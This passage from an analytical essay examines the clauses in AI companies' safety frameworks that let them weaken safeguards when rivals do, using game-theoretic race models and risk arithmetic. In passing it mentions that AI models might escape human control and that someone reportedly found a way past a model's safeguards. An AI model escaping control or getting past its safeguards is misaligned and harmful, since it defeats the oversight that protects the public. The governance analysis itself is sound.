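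Han and colleagues include developers that begin safely and then copy whatever their rival did in the previous round. They are somewhat like a company with a competitor clause, since they lower their safety because a rival did, but they return to safety just as quickly if the rival does. Adding them to the short race does not move the boundaries.

People also seem to copy each other. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reports a laboratory experiment in which 338 participants played a similar game. Among players who were level with their opponent and had just played safe, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen unsafely. Once the analysis accounted for the opponent's previous choice, a player's own previous choice did not reliably predict the next one, although players who opened with an unsafe choice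 were still somewhat more likely to make others.

This is evidence that one competitor's conduct can influence another's, but rather weak evidence for a ratchet. The researchers found the opponent's effect in an exploratory analysis after their original predictions about risk had failed, and they caution against interpreting it as causal. Copying also worked in both directions, since players were more likely to switch back to safety when their opponent had been safe. No player had published a standard that they might be reluctant to break or slow to restore.

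In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can adjust their speed at any moment, from a complete pause to full speed. A safety line rises steadily as safety research advances. While either firm's capability is above the line, there is a continuous risk of a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. The firms can race, or they can pace themselves so that neither goes above the line.

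Racing makes profits grow faster as long as nothing goes wrong. If two evenly matched firms would see profits grow by 10% a year when both race and 6% when both hold back, then both are better off holding back once racing carries a risk of disaster equivalent to more than 4% a year. But either firm might still gain by breaking away, so they may race even when holding back would be better for both. Fudenberg and Koh find that firms race when the risk is low and that racing is unstable when the risk is high. In between, either pattern can last, because each firm wants to do what the other does.

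That middle range is the closest any of these models comes to a ratchet. If two firms are pacing and one releases something reckless, each may come to expect the other to race, and neither would gain by returning to restraint alone. Fudenberg and Koh do not model such a switch, though. Their main results use strategies that depend only on current capabilities and the current safety line, so how the firms got there makes no difference.

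They also find that secrecy makes pacing harder, because a firm that can hide its progress can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that ignorance is safest, but teams in their model choose only once. Information can therefore tempt those teams to cut corners but cannot help them respond to a rival. AI developers make many releases, which is a reason to give more weight to the later result.

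### What a ratchet would need

Armstrong and colleagues use the phrase "persistent ratchet effect" for the series of small cuts by which the teams reach their final level of safety. Nothing in their model stops that level from rising again. Suppose the two teams from the first example run the race three times, with an enmity of 0.5 throughout and gaps of 0.2, 0.1 and then 0.2 again. The leader's safety falls from 0.4 to 0.2 when the gap narrows, then returns to 0.4 when it widens. With a ratchet, safety would stay at 0.2 in the third race, and the probability of disaster would be 0.8 instead of 0.6.

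To produce that result, the model needs a standard that carries over from one race to the next. A simple version would be

next standard = the lower of the current standard and the weakest safeguards on any comparable released model.

This rule produces a ratchet only because it assumes one. In the third race the leader could return to 0.4, still win, and be better off. A useful model would have to explain why it does not. Perhaps customers have got used to a product without identity checks, or the staff who ran the checks have moved to other work. Managers may now require proof that the old level is necessary, as NASA's managers came to require proof of danger. The model would also need some penalty for breaking a published standard. Without one, a developer would do whatever the race rewarded, and its standard would have no effect.

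The race models also omit the point made in Birch's memo, that an attacker can misuse whichever AI model on sale has the least protection. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, only the winner's precautions matter. Han and colleagues' main model gives each unsafe developer its own setback. Alder's weakly protected AI model doesn't make Birch's safeguards less useful in either case.

This could also explain why standards would not recover. If attackers can freely switch between equally capable models, a single developer can remove most of the protection by dropping its identity checks, but restoring it requires all developers to have checks. Alder, Birch and Cedar might each prefer that all three have checks, yet each might be right that reinstating its own would achieve little. This kind of ratchet would not require anyone to forget the old standard or start seeing the new one as normal.

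Disasters may also affect developers unequally. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes that Armstrong and colleagues give every firm a payoff of zero after a disaster. That makes sense if the disaster destroys everything. But if a terrorist used Birch's model in an attack that killed a thousand people, Birch would probably face lawsuits and Alder might gain customers. Armstrong and colleagues' game-theoretic model omits this reason for Birch to keep its safeguards, though the reason would be weaker if nobody could tell which company's AI the attacker had used.

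If competition eases because a developer gains a comfortable lead or rivals agree to slow down, race models predict that safeguards will become stronger, whereas a ratchet would keep them where they were. If a developer cut safeguards during a close race, its failure to restore them after pulling ahead would be much better evidence for a ratchet than the original cut.

### When competition raises standards

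Rivals can also make each other more cautious. If the follower in the first example could bind itself to complete safety, the leader would have no need to cut corners and would choose complete safety too. The follower's expected payoff would rise from 0.2 to 0.5 and the leader's from 0.4 to 1. Similarly, in a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a firm that credibly commits to moving more slowly leads its competitors to slow down.

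A conditional commitment could work equally well in the first example. If the follower promised complete safety for as long as the leader did the same, the leader would gain nothing by breaking the arrangement, because it wins the race anyway. Fudenberg and Koh likewise show that the threat of future racing can lead firms to hold back now. This is the best theoretical argument for a competitor clause, but it assumes that the rival would be worse off if the first company matched its conduct, and that each can see what the other is doing. If the follower wrongly concludes that the leader has cut its safety, it will cut its own, and the leader will then have a real reason to respond. An unconditional promise would avoid this failure but would leave the company that made it exposed if the rival really had defected.

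The best-known case of competition raising standards comes from trade. As Vogel and Kagan recount in *Dynamics of Regulatory Change*, David Vogel argued in *Trading Up* (1995) that closer economic ties can sometimes strengthen consumer and environmental rules. He called this the California effect, after the state's strict car emission standards. Perkins and Neumayer (2010), in *Does the 'California effect' operate across borders?*, explain how it works. When a large market bars products that fall short of its rules, foreign manufacturers redesign theirs to keep selling there, and it is often cheaper to make one version for every market. Having paid for the redesign, they may then lobby for the same rules at home, where their local competitors would struggle to comply. German carmakers, which already met American emission standards for their exports, supported stricter European standards in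 the 1980s for this reason.

Perkins and Neumayer found that developing countries that exported cars and parts to places with stricter emission standards tended to have stricter standards themselves. Saikawa (2013), in *Policy Diffusion of Emission Standards*, studied 129 countries and also found a race to the top, including among poor countries, which she attributes to their efforts to stay competitive in export markets. But the effect does not seem to extend to environmental policy in general. Fredriksson and Millimet (2002), in *Is there a 'California effect' in US environmental policymaking?*, looked at what American states spent on reducing pollution between 1977 and 1994 and found that California had at best a minor influence on the others.

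The difference makes sense because a government can stop a dirty car at the border but cannot easily stop a clean car made in a dirty factory. The effect should therefore be strongest for AI safeguards that a large buyer or regulator can check and that a developer cannot cheaply limit to one market. Protection of model weights might be hard to limit this way, since a thief who steals a single copy can use it anywhere. Identity checks would probably be easier to limit, because if one large country required them, Alder could check only the customers there.

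Existing safety frameworks also lack a government that can exclude products, which is what makes the California effect work. They are more like the voluntary environmental codes that companies adopt for their own operations. Perkins and Neumayer note that such codes spread through trade and investment, but that a growing body of research finds they typically do little or nothing to improve the environmental performance of companies that sign up.

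## How competitor clauses entered company safety policies, 2023 to 2025

In September 2023, Anthropic adopted the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023). In it, Anthropic ruled out the argument of Birch's memo, writing that other companies' dangerous models would not make a dangerous model of its own acceptable. In October 2024, Anthropic allowed itself to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent protection. Williams and colleagues found that by October 2025, at least six of the thirteen organisations with safety frameworks compared their models with competitors' in some way.

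### Anthropic's emergency exception

Anthropic modelled its policy on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous organisms. Each "AI Safety Level" paired a set of dangerous abilities with safety measures. For example, a model reached level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks. Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release whenever its models' abilities called for safety measures it did not yet have, and to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

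According to a footnote, Anthropic might move a model back down a level if defences against biological or cyber attacks improved, or if dangerous information became more widely available. But it would not count information available from other companies' language models, because it wanted to avoid a "race to the bottom". Under this rule, a rival's chatbot that taught people to grow a pathogen could not lower the requirement, even though a new textbook with the same lesson could. The distinction makes sense as a way to stop companies from using each other's models to justify lower requirements, but it makes little sense as an estimate of added risk, since an attacker can learn from either source.

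The policy had one exception that involved other actors. Anthropic could imagine loosening its restrictions substantially in an "extreme emergency", such as when a rogue state was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent and AI could help to stop it. Anthropic would do this only in consultation with governments, and would make its case public as far as possible.

Williams and colleagues see this as a precursor of the later clause, but the reasoning is different. In the emergency, Anthropic would loosen its restrictions because the world needed a more powerful model for its defence. That exception, written in 2023, would not have helped Birch, which wanted to drop its identity checks because its model would add little to a danger that already existed.

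### A footnote in 2024

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 15 October 2024, also puts its competitor clause in a footnote. The clause applies if another developer passes, or is about to pass, a capability threshold without measures equivalent to Anthropic's, and so poses a serious risk to the world. In that case, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" because its own addition to the risk would be small. Anthropic promised that if it did so, it would acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

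The new clause was much wider than the old exception. Any developer could trigger it, including an ordinary commercial rival. It applied even if no catastrophe was imminent and Anthropic's AI could not help prevent one. Anthropic no longer had to consult governments before lowering its safeguards, though it would have to lobby one if it did. It could also lower them before a rival passed the threshold, as long as the rival was on track to pass it.

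The clause changed only the safeguards. The threshold for biological weapons still depended on what an attacker could do with the online resources of 2023, and Anthropic said in another footnote that it meant to measure risk against the world of that year. If Birch had used this policy, Alder's release could not have moved Birch's model below the threshold. Birch would have had to record that its model was above the threshold and explain why it was requiring less protection.

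The footnote is attached to a sentence about how Anthropic changes its policy. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body. Anthropic also promised to publish changes before they took effect. Using the clause therefore seems to have required a formal amendment, which is harder to make unnoticed than a decision about a single release.

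But Anthropic did little to draw attention to the clause. Its change log for version 2.0 describes the eleven changes the company considered most notable, such as less frequent testing and a new threshold for AI research. The competitor clause is not among them, although it allowed a comparison the company had explicitly rejected a year earlier.

Anthropic kept the footnote when it revised the policy in May 2025, according to Williams and colleagues. The next version Anthropic lists is version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), from February 2026, which added a separate appendix on competitors.

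### Google makes its adoption depend on others

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon each published their first in February 2025. Google already had one, and on 4 February it released version 2.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), which added a comparison of Google's models with competitors' models.

Google described the safety of advanced AI as a global public good, meaning that everyone benefits from it no matter who provides it. It argued that some protective measures lose much of their value to society unless every developer of a sufficiently capable model takes them. Google said its own adoption of the framework "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols".

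The argument works best for the security of model weights. Google used the research organisation RAND's security scale and recommended level 4 for a model that could fully automate AI research at a competitive cost. Google accepted that such strong security might slow innovation considerably, and stressed that the whole field had to adopt it. If Google protected its weights this well and an equally capable rival did not, thieves would steal the rival's. Google would have borne the full burden of the protection with little benefit to society.

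Google's sentence was broader than Anthropic's footnote. It covered the whole framework, and it applied if other companies failed to adopt similar rules, even if no rival had crossed a threshold. Google attached no other conditions and did not promise to tell anyone if it changed course. It also called its measures recommendations for the industry, which leaves some doubt about how much it had originally promised.

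Of all the competitor clauses, Google's comes closest to the conditional promises that can sustain restraint in game theory, where each side holds back as long as the other does. Such a promise works only if the other companies know what to do to keep it in force. Google did not say which companies had to adopt similar protocols, how similar they had to be, or by when.

### Comparisons inside the threshold

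Meta's framework includes a comparison with other models in its threshold definitions. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Meta asks how far a model would "uniquely enable" one of several attacks that could end in catastrophe. A model reaches the critical threshold only if the attack "would not occur without this particular model", according to the definition Williams and colleagues reproduce from Meta's appendix. Meta promises to stop development if a model reaches that threshold and the company cannot reduce the risk.

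Suppose that Alder's model can help a terrorist group make a certain pathogen, and that Birch later releases an equally capable one. Under Meta's test, Birch's model is not critical, because without it the group would use Alder's and the attack would still happen. The same reasoning now applies to Alder's model, because without it the group would use Birch's. On a literal reading, therefore, a model that reaches Meta's threshold on its own stops reaching it once another developer releases an equally capable one.

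Meta may apply its definition less literally and compare each model with a world that has no models of that ability, which would avoid the problem. Williams and colleagues find it unclear how the company applies the test in practice.

A test like Meta's is also harder for outsiders to monitor than a clause like Anthropic's. Under Anthropic's policy, the company must accept that its own model has passed the threshold before it can relax the requirements in response to a rival. Under Meta's definition, a rival's model can keep Meta's own model below the threshold, so Meta would have no relaxed requirement to announce.

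Microsoft's and Amazon's references to other models are weaker. When Microsoft decides whether a model has a dangerous ability, it considers how much help the model gives beyond "currently available tools and information", including open-weight models, which anyone may download. Amazon asks whether a model gives material help beyond public research and existing tools, and gives internet search as an example. Williams and colleagues point out that "existing tools" might include competitors' models, but Amazon does not say so.

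Neither company ties a particular safeguard to a particular rival's behaviour. But neither fixes its comparison at a date, as Anthropic did with 2023, so a model has to offer more help to count as dangerous each time public tools improve. Microsoft's reference to open-weight models is easier to defend than a comparison with a rival's online service, because nobody can take back a model once people have downloaded it, whereas Alder could turn on its identity checks at any time.

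### OpenAI's conditions

OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, sorted models into four levels of risk, and the company promised to release a model only if safeguards brought its risk down to "medium" or lower. The framework did not compare OpenAI's models with competitors'. Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025, replaced the four levels with two capability thresholds: High, for models that significantly increase an existing danger, and Critical, for models that create a new kind of danger. Its "Marginal risk" section is the most detailed competitor clause of the period.

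The clause applies if another developer develops or releases a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower the safeguards it requires in the same area, such as biology or cybersecurity, if it meets all of these conditions:

1. It has rigorously confirmed that this has happened.
2. It judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
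3. It publicly acknowledges the change.
4. It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.
5. It shares information to support that claim.

OpenAI would find it hard to rigorously confirm the abilities and safeguards of a model that a rival offers as an online service. When OpenAI tests its own models, it uses a version that almost never refuses a dangerous question, because refusals can hide what a model can do. It normally has no such version of a competitor's model. If a rival's model declines to explain how to grow a pathogen, OpenAI cannot tell whether the model lacks the ability or has good safeguards. If the model gives a correct and detailed answer, OpenAI learns both that it has the ability and that its safeguards are weak. OpenAI could train the refusals out of an open-weight model. The clause also covers systems that a rival has developed but not released, and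 for those OpenAI would depend on what the rival disclosed or what leaked.

Even if the rival's model gave a dangerous answer, OpenAI would not know whether the rival's safeguards are comparable, because the rival might be monitoring accounts and ban the tester a day later. To find out, OpenAI would have to misuse the service repeatedly and wait to see whether it was banned, or ask the rival for its records. Williams and colleagues note that companies have occasionally collaborated on evaluations. A rival that agreed to this could answer much of the question, but companies have little reason to help a competitor show that their own safeguards are poor.

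The second condition requires an estimate of total risk before and after the change. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It gives no figure for how much the chance of such harm must rise to count as a "meaningful" increase.

Public acknowledgement is the easiest condition to meet. OpenAI set no deadline for it and did not promise to name the rival or list the safeguards it had dropped, though outsiders would need both details to check the decision. Publishing them could also cause harm, because attackers who read that Alder's model answers questions about pathogens would know to use it.

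The fourth condition sets a floor, but it may be a low one. Suppose Birch's standard is to block 99% of dangerous requests and Alder blocks 60%. Under the fourth condition alone, Birch could drop to 61%, because it would still be more protective than Alder. The second condition would have to prevent most of that drop. It is also harder to tell which company is more protective when their safeguards differ in kind. If one has the better filter and the other has the better identity checks, each can believe it is more protective than the other.

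The wording of the fourth condition works against a ratchet in one way, because OpenAI promised to *keep* its safeguards above the other developer's. If that is a continuing duty and Alder improves its filter to 95%, Birch would have to exceed 95%. Anthropic's footnote has no similar wording, so a lowered requirement could stay lowered after the rival had improved. However, OpenAI's duty could lapse if a third developer with weak safeguards appeared and OpenAI cited that developer instead.

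Limiting the change to one area works better for filters than for security. OpenAI can loosen its biology filter and leave its cybersecurity filter alone, but anyone who steals a model's weights gets all of its abilities, so weaker security would expose them all. The clause would give some protection if the model had also reached the High threshold in cybersecurity, because OpenAI would still have to meet that threshold's security requirements.

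It is also unclear what the clause permits for Critical capability. In each area, OpenAI promised to halt further development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards. As of April 2025 it had not yet specified them, so there was no safeguard standard for the clause to lower. OpenAI did not say whether it could continue development if a rival had a Critical model.

### OpenAI's second comparison with rivals

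Another part of OpenAI's framework also considers competitors, but with none of these conditions. Before each release of a model above a threshold, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of staff, decides whether the planned safeguards are sufficient. The group takes into account the "baseline risk from other deployments", which it assesses from rivals' models above the same threshold and public evidence of their safeguards.

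A rival's weak protection can influence OpenAI's decision in two ways. OpenAI can invoke the competitor clause, meet its five conditions and announce that it has adjusted its requirement. Or the committee can decide that, with Alder's model already on sale, a somewhat weaker filter is enough to meet the existing requirement. Under the framework, OpenAI is supposed to publish its reasons for major releases, which might include the comparison with Alder, but it may summarise or redact them.

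The committee only makes recommendations. The chief executive, or someone they appoint, makes the final decision and can do so without the committee. The board may reverse that decision. Nobody outside the company has to agree that the conditions are met.

In its change log, OpenAI described the new section as a clarification of its focus on marginal risk. That understates the change, because the first framework had no such provision. OpenAI was more open in its announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which lists the clause and its main conditions among the improvements.

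### Reactions in April 2025

Safety experts were split over the new framework, Goldman and Kahn reported in *Fortune* the next day (*OpenAI updated its safety framework*, 2025). Several praised OpenAI for publishing it and for making the risk categories clearer. Much of the criticism concerned other changes, especially OpenAI's decision to stop testing models for their ability to manipulate people. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, objected that the framework no longer required tests of models that had received additional training, but he was glad overall to see the update.

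Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, criticized the competitor clause most sharply. He thought it warned of a race to the bottom, and took it as a sign that the company's safety promises were not "carved in stone" and that competitive pressure governed its decisions. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit focused on risks to human survival, said the race to the bottom was speeding up. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried about companies changing their standards just as their models approached particular risks, though she did not single out the clause.

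Marcus and Tegmark were predicting what OpenAI would do, and neither pointed to a safeguard it had lowered because of a rival. The article also left out the conditions when it quoted OpenAI's permission to adjust its requirements, and reported that the company would consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a competitor had already released a similar one. The clause is narrower, since OpenAI would still have to keep stronger safeguards than the competitor and show that overall risk had not meaningfully risen. But the critics were right that OpenAI's promise had become conditional, because its 2023 limit on releases did not depend on what any other company did.

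### Google removes its sentence

Five months later Google moved in the other direction. Version 3.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), published on 22 September, dropped the sentence saying that Google might not adopt its safety measures if other companies did not adopt similar ones. Google kept the argument about public goods and still held that its measures would protect society only if others took similar ones.

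This deletion is evidence against a one-way ratchet, in which permissions only accumulate. Google removed the broadest permission that any of these companies had written for itself, less than eight months after introducing it and while the clauses at Anthropic and OpenAI were in force.

Google also brought competitors into its ordinary release decisions. When it judges whether a model that could be misused is safe enough to release, it may now consider what other public models can do and how well their developers protect them. Google reasons that its own release probably adds little risk if those models are similarly capable and have few safeguards. The corresponding passages of version 2.0 did not include this comparison. Google does not apply it to models that could accelerate AI research, and considers the model's own tendencies instead.

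The rules on security changed in a similar way. In February, Google said it might adjust its recommended security if a model was no more capable than widely available ones that had not demonstrably contributed to severe risks. By September, as Williams and colleagues quote the text, it was enough that competitors' models had "weaker security applied". The policy no longer required some evidence that those models were harmless.

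Google's actual standard may therefore have fallen even though the company removed its broadest exception. The deleted sentence was vague, and invoking it would have meant abandoning a published framework. The new wording gives employees a specific reason to accept a specific release while still following the framework. Google published no further version until April 2026, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of that update.

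### What the companies permitted, and why

| Company | Date | Trigger | Conditions | Disclosure duty in the provision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | A reckless actor is about to cause a global catastrophe | AI would help in defence; governments consulted | Present the case publicly as far as possible |
| Anthropic | October 2024 | A rival passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | The rival poses a serious risk to the world; Anthropic would add little | Acknowledge the overall risk; press for US regulation |
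| Google | February 2025 | Other developers do not adopt similar protocols | None | None |
| Meta | February 2025 | The attack could happen without Meta's model | None; the comparison is part of the threshold | None |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | Current tools, including open-weight models, already give similar help | None; one part of a wider assessment | None |
| Amazon | February 2025 | Public research or existing tools already give similar help | None; the comparison is part of the threshold | None |
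| OpenAI | April 2025 | A rival develops or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards | Rigorous confirmation; no meaningful rise in overall risk; safeguards stay above the rival's | Acknowledge the change; share supporting information |
| Google | September 2025 | Similarly capable public models have weaker safeguards | None; one factor among several | None |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all defended these provisions by arguing that one company's precautions achieve less when others do not take them. Williams and colleagues observe that none of the frameworks mentions the risk of falling behind competitors, although safeguards can be slow and expensive to build. The omission does not show that this risk was the real motive. Strong safeguards can also help a company commercially, for example by attracting cautious customers or preparing it for later regulation. But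 a company that worried only about wasted effort would have less need to relax a safeguard it had already built and paid for, unless the safeguard was expensive to run or drove customers away.

The order of the dates might suggest that the companies copied each other's competitor clauses, and they did borrow other material. OpenAI credits Anthropic's policy for the reports OpenAI writes on each model's abilities and safeguards, and Meta's framework for some of the criteria it uses to choose which risks to track. It credits nobody for the competitor clause. The promises made in Seoul also help explain why so many of these texts appeared within a few months. If OpenAI did have Anthropic's footnote in mind, it wrote a stricter version. Anthropic's footnote did not require the company to keep its safeguards above the rival's, and it let the company act before the rival had crossed a threshold.

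### Permission and use

Writing a clause does not complete a ratchet. Anthropic and OpenAI both wrote that a rival *might* act recklessly in the future, and neither named a company that had done so. Anthropic's text did become weaker, because it now allowed a comparison that the company had previously ruled out. But neither document contains the first two signs of a ratchet, a crossing by a rival and a decision that cites it.

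Williams and colleagues reviewed these provisions in October 2025 and report no case in which a company had used one. This is reasonably good evidence that Anthropic's footnote and OpenAI's formal clause had not been used, because both companies had promised to announce publicly if they lowered their safeguards on these grounds. A company could still lower its safeguards without an announcement, but that would violate its framework and so would not count as using the exception.

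The absence of an announcement shows little about whether the other provisions have been used. Google could count a rival's weak filter in favour of a release, OpenAI's committee could do the same under its ordinary review, and Meta could find that its model did not uniquely enable an attack. None of these provisions requires the company to say that a competitor's conduct changed its decision. An outsider would have to look for evidence of that in the company's published reasons for a release, or compare the model's safeguards with those on earlier models.

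## Whether measuring risk against rivals lets total risk grow

Competitor clauses depend on the claim that matching a rival's weaker safeguards adds little risk. Williams and colleagues examined this claim in October 2025. They think measuring the risk a model adds is generally sensible, but found that the comparison with rivals works only under conditions that may well not hold. They think nobody should accept this comparison as best practice without much more analysis and public discussion. Part of the dispute is about how attackers behave, which is hard to find out, and the rest is a matter of arithmetic.

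### The case for matching a rival

If Birch's memo is right and everyone Birch turns away goes to Alder, a filter on Birch's model prevents no attacks. The filter still blocks some honest biology students, and it uses staff and computing power that could go to a protection that works. Williams and colleagues grant that the reasoning is intuitive, since a company might fairly ask why it should pay for safeguards that do not make the world appreciably safer.

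The argument is strongest for the security of model weights. If anyone can download an equally capable model for free, a thief gains little by stealing Birch's. According to Williams and colleagues, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI appears to let developers take open models into account when they decide how much security they need, but it is less clear whether they may do the same for safeguards against misuse.

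Critics of government restrictions use the argument too. In 2026 Anthropic withdrew some models after the US government restricted them, reportedly because someone had found a way past the safeguards on its Fable model. *America Is Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance*, an American Enterprise Institute commentary, objects that weaker models with the same flaw had been on sale since October 2025. That is a fair reason to ask the government for an explanation. But an attacker would find the older models a poor substitute if they can do less, because the same flaw exposes more dangerous abilities in a stronger model.

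### Where refused attackers go

The value of Birch's filter depends on what happens to the people it turns away. Suppose that Alder's model has no filter, and that Birch is thinking of loosening its own so that it blocks 65% of dangerous requests instead of 95%. (These figures are invented, as are all the others in the worked examples below.) Let s be the share of refused attackers who switch to Alder. With the tight filter, the share of Birch's would-be attackers who get help from one company or the other is 0.05 + 0.95s. With the loose filter it is 0.35 + 0.65s. The harm from loosening is the difference:

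0.30 × (1 − s)

Birch's memo assumed that every refused attacker switches (s = 1), in which case loosening the filter does no harm. But if 90% switch, three more in every hundred get help, and if half switch, fifteen more do.

Williams and colleagues list three conditions that would have to hold for the risk of misuse to stay the same. Attackers must know about the less protected model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together. The first two determine s. An attacker may never have heard that Alder's model is dangerous and may try the best-known product instead. Switching is probably easy in most cases, but moving from an online service to a model that users run themselves can take hardware and skill. This matters because biology filters are largely meant to stop novices, who are probably also the least able to find and run an obscure model.

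Williams and colleagues consider the third condition the least likely to hold. Two models with different strengths can be more useful to an attacker than either alone. An attacker might plan an experiment with Alder's model and use Birch's to work out why it failed. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* cites research in which open-source models working together did better on various tasks than single models with specialised training. The formula above leaves this out, because it treats help from either company as equally good and help from both as no better. So loosening the filter could do harm even if every refused attacker switched.

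The argument for matching a rival can still be right in some cases. If s is 0.98 and the models have the same strengths, Birch's filter achieves very little. But Birch would need evidence that s is that high, and the people who could provide it are attackers.

### Accidents and loss of control

The argument is much weaker for unintended harm, because users don't seek out the model most likely to hurt them. Suppose bad medical advice seriously harms one user in a million when a company lacks a particular safeguard. Alder has 20 million users and no safeguard, so 20 people are harmed. If Birch removes the safeguard for its own 30 million users, another 30 are harmed, regardless of Alder's record. Williams and colleagues apply the same reasoning to chatbots that worsen delusions or assist suicide attempts. They think wider effects on society may also grow with the number of risky models in use.

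They expect the argument to fail most clearly for models that escape human control. If one model has a 1% chance of escaping, adding a second with the same independent chance raises the chance that at least one escapes to 1.99%, and with five models it is 4.9%. Escaped models might also exchange code or make each other's behaviour worse. The chances may not be independent, however. Companies use similar training methods, so a flaw in one model may be present in all of them, which would make the total risk lower than these figures. But a shared flaw could also cause several models to escape at once.

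If a developer counts only the risk its own model adds, a release can also look more acceptable when the models are more dangerous. If each of two models has an independent 50% chance of causing a catastrophe, the second raises the total risk from 50% to 75%, an addition of 25 percentage points. If each has a 90% chance, the second raises the total from 90% to 99%, an addition of only nine points. The useful comparison would be with a world in which neither company releases its model, but neither can bring that about alone.

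Courts have dealt with similar reasoning. Williams and colleagues describe a worker who spends a career in five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's owner can say that its failure to protect the worker made no difference, because exposure at the other four would have caused the cancer anyway. Courts in some jurisdictions would still hold every owner liable. A developer that recognised a risk, built a safeguard and then weakened it because of a competitor might be especially exposed to liability, since it would struggle to claim that it could not have foreseen the harm.

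### One careless company sets the level

Williams and colleagues think that one defector could lower the others' standards even if companies could assess their rivals perfectly. Consider a margin rule, under which a developer's safeguards must be better than the weakest rival's by a set amount. Suppose the share of dangerous requests that Birch's filter blocks must be at least five percentage points higher than the weakest rival's. If that rival loosens its filter twice, Birch's minimum falls by the same amount each time.

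| Stage | Weakest rival blocks | Birch must block | Birch may let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 90% | 95% | 5% |
| After the first slip | 80% | 85% | 15% |
| After the second slip | 60% | 65% | 35% |

Birch is now allowed to let through seven times as many dangerous requests as at the start, though it has always been more careful than its rival. If Cedar and two other companies follow the same rule, one company has lowered the requirement for four others. Players in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* tended to follow an opponent's unsafe choices without a rule allowing it, so written permission probably wouldn't make companies less inclined to follow each other.

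A company can start a decline in safeguards without being reckless. Williams and colleagues note that Meta weighs a model's benefits as well as its risks when deciding how to release a model below its critical threshold. Meta could reasonably decide that a very useful model needs fewer safeguards. A competitor that looks only at Meta's safeguards could then treat that decision as a reason to lower its own, even if its model has fewer benefits.

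The margin rule does not necessarily create a ratchet, because Birch has to tighten its filter again if its weakest rival does. The level can fall only if a company breaks the rule or makes a mistake, because the rule requires even the weakest company to do better than the others.

Total risk can grow through mistakes alone, even if every company sincerely follows the rule. Suppose Alder and Birch both block 95% of dangerous requests, but each underestimates the other by ten points because it cannot see all of the other's protections. Birch believes that Alder blocks 85% and lowers its own filter to 90%. At its next review, Alder believes that Birch blocks 80% and lowers its filter to 85%. Birch then goes down to 80%. The standard keeps falling because each company's ten-point error is larger than the five-point margin it tries to keep over the other. Errors in this direction are plausible.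 Williams and colleagues warn that companies may overrate their own safeguards and underrate their competitors', and that commercial pressure could strengthen both tendencies. Companies also seem to lack rigorous ways to measure how well even their own safeguards work.

### Fifteen acceptable releases

The gradual "risk creep" that the Frontier Model Forum describes can happen even if every developer follows the rules and nobody makes a mistake. Suppose the yearly chance of a mass-casualty biological attack was 1% in 2023, and a step rule lets any company release a model that adds no more than 0.1 percentage points to the risk that already exists when it is released. If five developers release three models each, and every model adds the full 0.1 points, all fifteen pass and the yearly risk rises to 2.5%.

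Whether the risk would grow this much depends on how the models relate to each other. If each creates its own independent 0.1% chance of an attack, the total is 2.47%, slightly less than the simple sum because two attacks could fall in the same year. If instead all fifteen models are equally dangerous and attackers can switch freely between them, the first model adds 0.1 points and the other fourteen add nothing, so the total stays at 1.1%. In that case, the step rule is harmless and refusing the later releases would not reduce the risk.

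In a third case, probably closer to how AI develops, attackers can switch freely between models, but each new model is slightly more dangerous than the last. Attackers always use the most dangerous model available, so each release raises the risk by 0.1 percentage points, and after fifteen releases it is again 2.5%. When attackers can switch, a new model adds no risk if it only repeats what is already available, but a more dangerous one still does.

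A developer can also get around the step rule by taking smaller steps. If Birch plans a model that would add 0.3 points, it can release two intermediate versions first, each of which becomes part of the baseline for the next. Koessler and colleagues noted in 2024 that it was unclear whether the baseline should include a company's own earlier systems or only those of its competitors. Excluding Birch's own models from the baseline would close this loophole. A yearly allowance for each developer would also close it, but five developers with allowances of 0.1 points each could still add half a point every year.

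*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* warns that comparing new models only with existing ones could easily make total risk grow exponentially. Under the step rule, total risk grows linearly, because each release may add the same absolute amount. Growth would be exponential if the limit were a percentage of the existing risk, because each increase would allow a larger one next time. For example, if each release could raise the risk by a tenth of its current level, fifteen releases could raise it from 1% to about 4.2%.

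### Counting from a fixed date

In *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, Alaga and Chen distinguish two baselines, because companies often leave unclear which one they use. A "pre-AI" baseline is a world without modern AI systems, such as one with only the technology of 2023. A "post-AI" baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. The step rule uses the second, which moves with every release.

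A fixed cap would instead count all the risk that AI has added since 2023 and allow no more than 0.5 points. If each model adds 0.1 points, the first five releases reach the cap and the sixth has to wait, even though it is no more dangerous than the first. The sixth could be released if its developer made it add no risk, or if someone reduced the risk from the models already on sale.

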